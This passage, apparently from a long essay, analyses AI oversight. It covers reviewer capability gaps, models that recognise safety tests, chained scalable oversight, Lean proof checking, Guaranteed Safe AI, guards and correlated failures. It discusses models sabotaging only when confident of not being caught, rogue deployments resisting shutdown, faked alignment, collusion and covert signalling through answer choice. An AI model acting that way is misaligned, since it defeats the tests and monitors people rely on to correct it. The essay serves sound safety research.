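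The gap may also be growing faster. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At twice the rate, a one-year lag would leave a reviewer about as far behind as a two-year lag used to.

Human overseers are the extreme case, because their abilities hardly change from one year to the next. They can use AI assistants, but the safety argument then depends on the assistants too.

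Even a brand-new overseer may lag at judging work, which is what oversight requires. Time horizons measure how well a model does a task. Developers find it easiest to train models on tasks that a computer can check, and judgement is harder to train. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in METR's tests were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also did poorly at designing new AI evaluations, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that task within a year. If this pattern continues, AI will produce more and more work that neither people nor other models can judge well.

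### A stronger overseer is harder to clear

The inability argument for trusting the overseer gets weaker each time a newer model replaces the overseer, even though replacement is the obvious remedy.

Whether an older or a newer reviewer is the better choice depends on the threat. Suppose an older reviewer misses 30% of harmful actions because it doesn't understand them, and has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal, in which case it lets everything through. A newer reviewer misses only 5%, but has a 3% chance of being disloyal. If an honest reviewer's misses are independent, the results are:

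| Chance that the reviewer misses | Older reviewer | Newer reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| a single harmful action | 30% | 8% |
| all of 20 harmful actions | 0.1% | 3% |

The newer reviewer is much better at stopping a single disastrous action. The older one is better at exposing a model that misbehaves repeatedly, because having 20 chances to catch it makes up for poor understanding but not for disloyalty. The figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the 0.1% or the 3%. Still, the example shows that choosing the most capable reviewer can be a mistake, and so can choosing the most trusted one.

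Inability arguments can become outdated quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

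A good record among earlier models is also reassuring partly because those models were probably unable to hide bad aims. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, considers a model with bad aims that keeps a clean record to avoid being caught. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because they lacked the skills to keep it up without some visible failure. If later models have those skills, their clean records will be weaker evidence of good aims, so a developer could lose the argument from inability and the argument from past behavior at the same time.

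The size of each improvement in capability also matters. Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than earlier models had been of theirs, so Anthropic gave less weight to experience with those models. In one study, Anthropic deliberately trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to be misaligned. It says the difference in capability "significantly limits" its confidence that the findings apply to Mythos Preview.

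### Situations nobody certified the fallback for

People give more capable systems harder work and more freedom. In the same report, Anthropic says serious harm would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It considers the risk higher if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. Mythos Preview was already working more autonomously than any earlier Claude model.

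An unchanged fallback can fail more often as AI grows more capable, because the AI may face more unfamiliar situations. Suppose an AI agent's fallback is to stop and wait for a person, and stopping causes damage in 1% of routine situations and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of situations are unfamiliar, stopping causes damage 1.3% of the time. If a more capable agent takes on more ambitious work, and 20% of its situations are unfamiliar, the rate rises to 6.8%, even though every earlier test of the fallback was accurate.

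In a Simplex architecture, the gate keeps the machine in states from which engineers have shown that the fallback works. If the controller became more ambitious, the gate would reject more of its commands. Most AI agents have no such boundary. The lunar robots designed by Huang and colleagues come closer, since they must verify every precondition before an irreversible action. But someone has to list the irreversible actions, and the list must grow as a robot learns to do more kinds of work.

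Tests can also come too late. Developers often invited outside evaluators only shortly before a public release, when the company might already have been using the model internally for some time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident happened much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

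### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters for a safety argument because developers rely on tests to judge both the overseer and the AI it oversees.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions about which kind each record was. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In all three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Overman and Bayati used as an overseer, was among the lowest at 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 was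 the highest. This modestly favours older overseers, whose test results may be more informative.

The rise in test awareness may depend more on training than on model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that a signal of test awareness inside models grew steadily with their size. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that making an open model ten times larger added only about 0.07 to its score for identifying tests, while training models to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Developers can't expect the problem to stay limited to the largest models or to one country. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

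Models sometimes mention that they might be in a test, which gives evaluators something to count. UK AISI did this in a series of simulated scenarios where a model working as a research assistant had opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, give the share of cases in which two Claude models raised the possibility:

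| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Preview (newer) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

The newer model mentioned being tested about half as often as the older one, but it was slightly better at identifying tests when the researchers asked both models to do so. Counting mentions therefore gives only a minimum for how often a model recognizes a test, and the count can fall even as newer models get better at recognizing tests.

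Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They call this initial evidence in favour of Opus 4.5 Preview, but say their tests might not catch a model that sabotages only when it is very confident it won't be detected.

This problem led an outside evaluator to decline to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model, according to a 2026 Anthropic document cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The model had so often said it was being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

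There is evidence that a model's behaviour can change when it recognises a test, though it need not. Li and colleagues cite experiments, including some in Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 documents, in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with test awareness. A model may behave better because it treats the situation as a graded test, or worse because it treats the situation as a simulation in which nothing is real.

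The more tests a model recognises, the weaker a clean record is as evidence that the model is loyal. Suppose a disloyal model would misbehave in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real use and in none of the tests it recognises.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that the disloyal model passes 100 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |

If the model recognises none of the tests, 100 clean results all but rule out disloyalty of this kind. If it recognises 99% of them, the same results provide almost no evidence. At 90%, the evaluator could make up for the lost evidence by running ten times as many tests, but no number of tests is enough if the model recognises every one.

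More realistic tests should help more than additional ones. Souly and colleagues rebuilt their test environment to resemble a real coding tool. On ordinary tasks, the models could then hardly tell simulated work from real work, and the best model was right only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real use did, partly because the tasks were unusual. Better simulated tools can't hide the fact that a model is facing a rare, high-stakes decision. But if real decisions of that kind look equally suspicious, a model may behave the same way in tests and in real use, and the test is still informative.

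Awareness of tests is one of several changes that make AI harder to oversee. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Can each generation vouch for the next?

If a large capability gap is the problem, developers could try to cross it in small steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one. If the oversight worked, the stronger model would become trusted and oversee the next. Something like this already happens. In the UK AISI study, Sonnet 4.5 ran the simulations that tested Opus 4.5 Preview.

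Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this *nested scalable oversight* and estimate how often it would work. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and rate both with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and the opponent's is H,

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

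Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

Each AI model also has a general rating, for which Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. They fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with the general rating, one line for overseers and one for opponents. To cross a general gap in n equal steps, the overseer has to win every time, so

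P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p comes from the Elo formula. Taking more steps makes each one easier but adds another chance to fail.

In a game where each extra point of general ability is worth one game point to either side, two equally able models each win half the time if the game favours neither side. If the game gives the overseer a built-in advantage of 400 points, the overseer beats an equally able opponent 91% of the time.

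| Steps | Gap per step | Success with no advantage | Success with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | 52% |

Without an advantage, extra steps only lower the success rate. The overseer wins at most half the time at each step, however small the gap, so a chain of n steps succeeds at most (1/2)ⁿ of the time. With the advantage, two steps are better than one, but by only eight percentage points. If the gap grows to 800, one step succeeds 9% of the time, and the best chain, which has four steps, succeeds 33% of the time. Small steps therefore help more as the gap grows, but they don't restore the success rate of the smaller gap.

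A safety argument would need far better odds. For a chain across 400 points to succeed 99% of the time, the overseer's built-in advantage would have to be about 1,120 points, enough to beat an equally able opponent about 630 times for every loss.

Developers would also have to keep repeating the process as AI improves. If each chain fails 1% of the time and they need a new one every four months, the chance that none has failed drops to half after about 23 years. At a failure rate of 10%, it drops to half after just over two years.

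Engels and colleagues then applied the calculation to four games that language models played. The table gives the estimated success at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly against the group | 13.5% |
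| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that someone planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate's success rate of 51.7% was the highest of the games, but less than two percentage points above chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Guessing almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher rate does not show that it is five times safer than the alternatives.

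The fitted lines are more encouraging. In debate, Mafia and the role-play, general ability improved overseers more than it improved their opponents. In debate and the role-play, stronger opponents did hardly any better than weaker ones. These kinds of oversight might therefore get easier for developers who keep their overseers close to the frontier. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped opponents more than overseers, but mainly because stronger models planted more working flaws, which were no harder to spot.

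All these numbers come from models available by early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Current models are far more capable, and the straight lines may not extend to them. The researchers also prompted models to act as opponents, and a model playing that role may not behave like one with bad aims of its own.

The product formula treats the steps as independent. If each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time, as in the example with an advantage, the chain succeeds 58% of the time when failures are independent, 76% when both steps always fail together, and 52% when they never do. Shared weaknesses would do less damage here than in a system with several backups, because one failed step is enough to break the chain. Errors in the estimated success rates are a bigger worry. If the real rate at each of four steps is 80% instead of 85%, the chain's success rate falls from 52% to 41%.

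A more basic problem is that researchers know who won a game, whereas a failed step in real oversight may look exactly like a successful one. An overseer that wrongly approves a new model reports the same result as one that rightly approves it, and the new model then begins reviewing its successor. The formula also assumes that a model can be trusted once its overseer has won, but an overseer can catch a planted flaw in one program without establishing that the model will review other models honestly.

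### Guarantees that do not weaken

Some guarantees don't depend on how capable the untrusted component is. The cart on its track stays in its ellipse whether a beginner, a neural network or a future AI chooses the commands, provided the gate works, the equations of motion are right and nothing bypasses the gate. The proof covers every possible sequence of commands, including any that a more capable controller might choose. Similarly, a better version of ComplexFastSort makes Sha's sorting program faster without affecting its guarantee.

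One can test whether a guarantee is of this kind by asking whether each of its assumptions would still hold with a much more capable component. "The car brakes at 8 m/s² on this road" would still hold, because friction doesn't depend on who is driving. "The sandbox has no exploitable flaw" might not, since a more capable model may find a flaw that others missed. The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, but it assumes that the judge's errors are random. That assumption becomes less plausible as debaters get better at finding questions that people consistently misjudge.

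A more capable controller is also more likely to cause harm when the gate's model of the world is slightly wrong. In the example of the car on the wet road, the decision module lets the car come within 25 m of an obstacle, but the car needs 50 m to stop. A controller that always keeps 60 m away would never reveal the error. A controller that has learned to save time would drive as close as the module allows, putting the car in danger on the first wet day.

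The guarantees therefore hold up best for machines whose behaviour engineers can describe accurately. The cart's equations, for example, fit on one line, but nobody can write equations like that for a conversation, a company's computer network or a research project. In those settings, an overseer's judgement has to replace the proof.

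## Can the trusted part be made small enough to verify?

One way to avoid relying on an overseer's judgement is to shrink the trusted part until engineers can prove it correct or a person can read all of it. This strategy has worked best in mathematics, where a small program can check proofs that nobody has time to read.

### How a small program checks a long proof

No mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". The proof assistant Lean reduces the problem in four steps:

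1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof, often with the help of programs that search for the next step.
3. Lean expands the proof into a complete record, in which every step applies a definition, an earlier theorem or a rule of logic.
4. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step against a fixed set of rules. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

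The AI and the search programs don't have to be reliable, because a correct kernel rejects every invalid proof, however many an AI submits. Sha's sorting program works the same way, but a proof checker has an even easier fallback. If the kernel rejects a proof, the theorem stays unproved, which harms nobody.

AI now writes mathematics faster than people can referee it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction used in the other two.

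Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. This is weak evidence in Lean's favour, because all three withdrawals had the same cause, and a single error would fall among the 55% without Lean code more than half the time by chance. The way the kernel works is better evidence. A proof that depends on a wrong sign contains an invalid step, so a correct kernel will reject it.

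### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The disproof was wrong because it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, and the same bug would have let someone "prove" any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

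Careful users also check their proofs with a second kernel written by a different programmer. Kumar's disproof passed one of these too, a checker called nanoda, because of an unrelated bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is sceptical of second checkers for this reason. The blogger knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, replies in effect that fooling both checkers took two separate bugs, and that nanoda's had been public and fixed for a week. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. This seems a fair defence, but Kumar could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A false proof is much more likely to get past both checkers if an AI is looking for bugs in each.

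The developers' longer-term answer is to verify the kernel itself. In October, Lean began to ship with con-leche, a kernel with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura, 2026). Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug would then go unnoticed only if it existed in both languages. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so trusting con-leche still requires a little trust in the old kernel.

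Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche. They did not have to take the AI's word for the result. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version that looks right is false because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

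That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but the opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the author tries to exclude zero but types "a < 0" instead of "a > 0". No natural number is below zero, so the theorem covers no cases, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

An expert would spot either slip in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement, and the Xena blogger has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because many mistakes in the definitions would have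 made it false.

The formal statement may also be correct but cover less than a reader expects. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Even when the main theorem is the same in both, a Lean check doesn't verify the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that the Lean code passed might have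 thought the original argument was sound.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version uses five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean establishes the theorem but the written argument still needs referees, though they don't say the written proof is wrong.

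### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want similar checks for AI systems that act in the world. Their *Guaranteed Safe AI* is a family of designs with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or a proven limit on the chance that it does not

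Proponents of verification argue that testing is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A proof covers every situation in the world model, however capable the AI is and whether or not it can recognise a test. Outsiders could check the proof without trusting the developer. AI could do much of the hard work of finding proofs, as it already does in mathematics.

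Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for having a theory of how a system behaves, but a weaker argument that such a theory is achievable for AI, since a bridge faces a far smaller range of situations than an AI agent in a company.

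### Is the world model good enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that a proof can cover only a simplified model of the world. Engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the craft would land safely.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post that defends the proposal, quotes Dickson and replies that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can give a range for a quantity, as long as the range includes the true value. For example, a model of a car's braking can allow for both dry and wet roads.

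This reply works when someone can find the range. On ice, a car travelling at 20 m/s might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 200 m to stop. If the model includes ice, the car must keep 200 m clear even in summer unless it can reliably detect ice, but leaving ice out means the guarantee doesn't apply when the road is icy. For a conversation or an office full of people, nobody knows how to choose a range wide enough to cover what actually happens and narrow enough to be useful.

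The post also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a more cautious backup system if they differ. The guarantee then depends again on a trusted fallback, but engineers would probably have certified that backup using the same model that has just made a wrong prediction. The warning may also come too late. On a wet road, a car's monitor may detect poor grip only when the car brakes and is already too close to an obstacle to stop.

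### Is the specification right?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are not easy to define formally. The defence is that a specification can be much narrower than a definition of harm. It can list the states that one system must avoid in one setting or, as in Black-Box Simplex, require only that a backup could still recover.

A narrow specification is easier to write, but someone has to think of everything it should forbid. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise Guaranteed Safe AI on this point. They find only three of the eight steps in engineering critical systems in the proposal: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. The other five, which they allow may be implicit, include finding the hazards and checking that the requirements deal with them. They consider these two among the most important and failure-prone steps.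 A better verifier would not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes if the requirements omitted the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

### How strong is the proof?

Dickson also thinks that most advocates expect proofs of a zero failure rate, which he considers unrealistic. The defenders say they have several kinds of guarantee in mind. The strongest is a proof that something never happens, such as two machines running at once. A weaker one limits a probability, such as a 1% chance that a component gets too hot. The weakest is an estimate that would become correct with enough computing time. Such an estimate seems a poor basis for a safety decision, because nobody may know how far off it is when the computation stops.

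Another objection is that proofs may hold only for short periods. The defenders would let the AI run for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. That works for a machine with a safe resting state, but an aircraft's approval could expire in mid-air.

An AI could also hide information in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 plans pass the verifier, picking one can convey 10 bits. The defenders suggest requiring a proof that no other answer is correct, so that the AI can only give the answer or withhold it. But most practical tasks have many acceptable answers. For those tasks, the defenders would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

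### From trusting the AI to trusting the model

If all of this works, people have to trust the world model and the specification instead of the AI. The defenders' best argument is that any approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that theirs puts those beliefs in writing, where people can examine them.

That is an advantage if people do examine them, but the 5,600 lines of group theory were public and their definitions still lacked a careful human check. A model of a national power grid might well be longer. It would also be harder to check, because someone would have to compare it with the grid, which changes. The defenders expect AI to help write such models, and they want people to be able to audit the result. Without that audit, the AI that wrote the model would again be a trusted component.

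They recommend the method for areas with good scientific understanding, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They don't think it suits problems that depend on what individual people do. They also don't think it suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

### Simple guards in narrow conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to avoid a detailed world model where possible. In their 2024 report, they recommend a *guard*, a component simple enough to verify by conventional methods, which overrides the AI when it breaks a rule. Their example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the sky. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can steer it back. Neither uses AI, so the safety argument needs no assumptions about the AI that flies the drone.

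Designers can sometimes change the task to suit the guard. A driverless shuttle bus on a shared road must recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, but one with its own track doesn't need sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings.

For cars on ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. In traffic, the guard might use radar and the emergency brake. On a highway, it might use cameras to see further ahead and slow the car earlier. A separate detector would recognise the conditions and select the right guard. This should reduce false alarms and abrupt stops, but the detector becomes a trusted component, like the curvature estimate in the parcel robot. Bloomfield and Rushby think its job may be simple enough to do without AI, though they have not shown this.

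Simple guards miss some kinds of accident. One American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which were forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

A guard that covers more hazards needs more information about its surroundings, which usually means using AI. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard relying on the same information could have followed its rules perfectly and still missed the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are "torn" between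 guards that engineers can verify but whose interventions may be unacceptably crude, and better guards that nobody can verify.

### Which tasks have a definition of "safe"?

How far trust can shrink depends on how much of what people want from a task they can write down as a test.

| Task | What a simple program can check | What remains to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | The items are the same and in order | The user wanted that order |
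| Prove a theorem | Every step follows the rules | The formal statement has the intended meaning |
| Keep a drone in its airspace | Its position is inside the boundary | The position is accurate, and staying inside is safe enough |
| Stop a car in time | v²/(2a) is less than the distance to the obstacle | The value of a is right for this road, and the sensors have found the obstacle |
| Write an honest research report | The figures match the data, and any formal proofs pass | The report gives a true impression of the research |

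The check on the list covers nearly everything the user cares about. The car's formula is just as exact, but its result can be wrong if the measurements that go into it are wrong. Better sensors and more cautious values can reduce that problem.

The problem with the research report is that nobody has a formula for checking whether it gives a true impression, rather than that a measurement is missing. A program could recalculate every figure in the report and find no errors, even if the author had run twenty experiments and described only the one that worked. A rule requiring the report to list every experiment would catch this if someone kept complete records. But the author could still put the failures in an appendix and draw too strong a conclusion from the success.

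This can happen without any dishonesty. Even if all the Lean code for the Lech paper is correct, a reader who knows only that the paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that the kernel checked its main theorem. To find out whether it did, someone who understands the subject has to read both the paper and the code.

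## What protection remains if the trusted component fails?

Every design so far requires trusting something, even if it is only a sensor or a definition. The bound that splits risk by whether that trust is justified gives a guarantee only for the cases where it is. In the other cases, safety depends on what other protections exist and whether the same problem disables them too.

In a *common-cause failure*, several protections fail at once from a single cause. On Air France Flight 447, the ice that made the autopilot disconnect also caused false readings on the instruments of the co-pilots, who were its backup.

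### What shared failures do to the odds

In safety engineering, *defence in depth* means stacking several protections, each meant to be enough by itself. Dung and Mai show how much this depends on the protections failing independently. If ten protections each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail together one time in ten, as often as a single protection would.

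Most real cases lie in between. Suppose two layers each fail 1 time in 100, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables both. That cause occurs 0.1% of the time, and each layer also fails by itself 0.9% of the time. The chance that both fail is

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108,

which is about 11 times the 0.0001 that independence predicts.

A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help. The chance that all three fail is about 0.001001, compared with one in a million if they failed independently. Halving the chance of the shared cause would help much more, cutting the two-layer risk to about 0.0006. If ten layers each fail one time in ten, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, the chance that all ten fail is still about 1%, or 100 million times what it would be if they failed independently.

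### Which alignment techniques would fail together?

Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. All seven techniques shape the model itself, so the analysis leaves out monitoring. Five of them are debate, iterated amplification, weak-to-strong training, training on ratings from people, and training on ratings from another AI. The sixth, *representation engineering*, finds patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them. The seventh, *Scientist AI*, is a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.

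| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Safe behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave broadly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
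| The model learns early in training to fake good aims | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

The three cheapest techniques (the two kinds of ratings and weak-to-strong training) share five of these weaknesses, so a developer who combines them has fewer separate protections than it seems. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

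Dung and Mai's table shows which conditions could defeat a technique, but not how likely they are to do so. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table indicates that deception and collusion would not defeat iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai warn in the text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory, and it seems more useful as a list of things to test than as an estimate of risk.

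### Programs written separately

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' results. The method assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent, which software engineers tested directly in the 1980s.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar signals come from a threatening missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 on a million more.

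Six of the programs never failed, and the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases where eight failed. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the program used. Knight and Leveson think some parts of a problem may be hard in a way that leads different people to the same mistake. They don't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

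Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that a program failed on about 702 cases on average, while a majority of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37, a reduction by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about 1 case, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from different combinations of agents, models and programming languages. They found 429 joint failures, against about 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues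 conclude that redundancy is worth having even without independence, and their results support this. But this roughly threefold reduction is much smaller than one would calculate by assuming independence.

Engineers also cannot establish independence by testing when the failure rates have to be very low. Butler and Finelli make this point about software for aircraft and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion runs. Engineers would have to observe many times that number of runs to check this.

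### One simple core or several complex versions

Sha argues for spending the effort on one simple, reliable core instead. The lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's slides, starts from three premises: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and every budget is finite. It models the chance that a program works without failure for a time t as

R = e^(−kCt/E),

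where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Three versions have to share the budget, so each gets a third of the effort.

Take a program that would run for ten years on average before failing if it received the whole budget. The formula gives these chances of getting through the first year:

| How the budget is spent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One version | 90.5% |
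| Three versions and a majority vote | 83.3% |
| One complex version and a backup a tenth as complex, half the budget each | 99.6% |

Foo summarises Sha's comparison as showing that a single version beats three voting versions "nearly all the time". But by the same formula, voting is more reliable once a single version would be more than about 95.6% reliable, and safety engineers usually need far better than that. Voting loses this advantage if more than about a third of each version's failures affect all three, because a version built with a third of the effort fails about three times as often as one built with all of it.

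The simple backup performs much better, but the calculation assumes a perfect switch, independent failures and a backup that can do the critical part of the job. In a car with power steering, the mechanical linkage meets that last condition because the driver can still steer, with more effort, if the power fails. Nobody knows of a comparably simple backup for reviewing a large software change or a research report, so AI developers tend to add more models instead.

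### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

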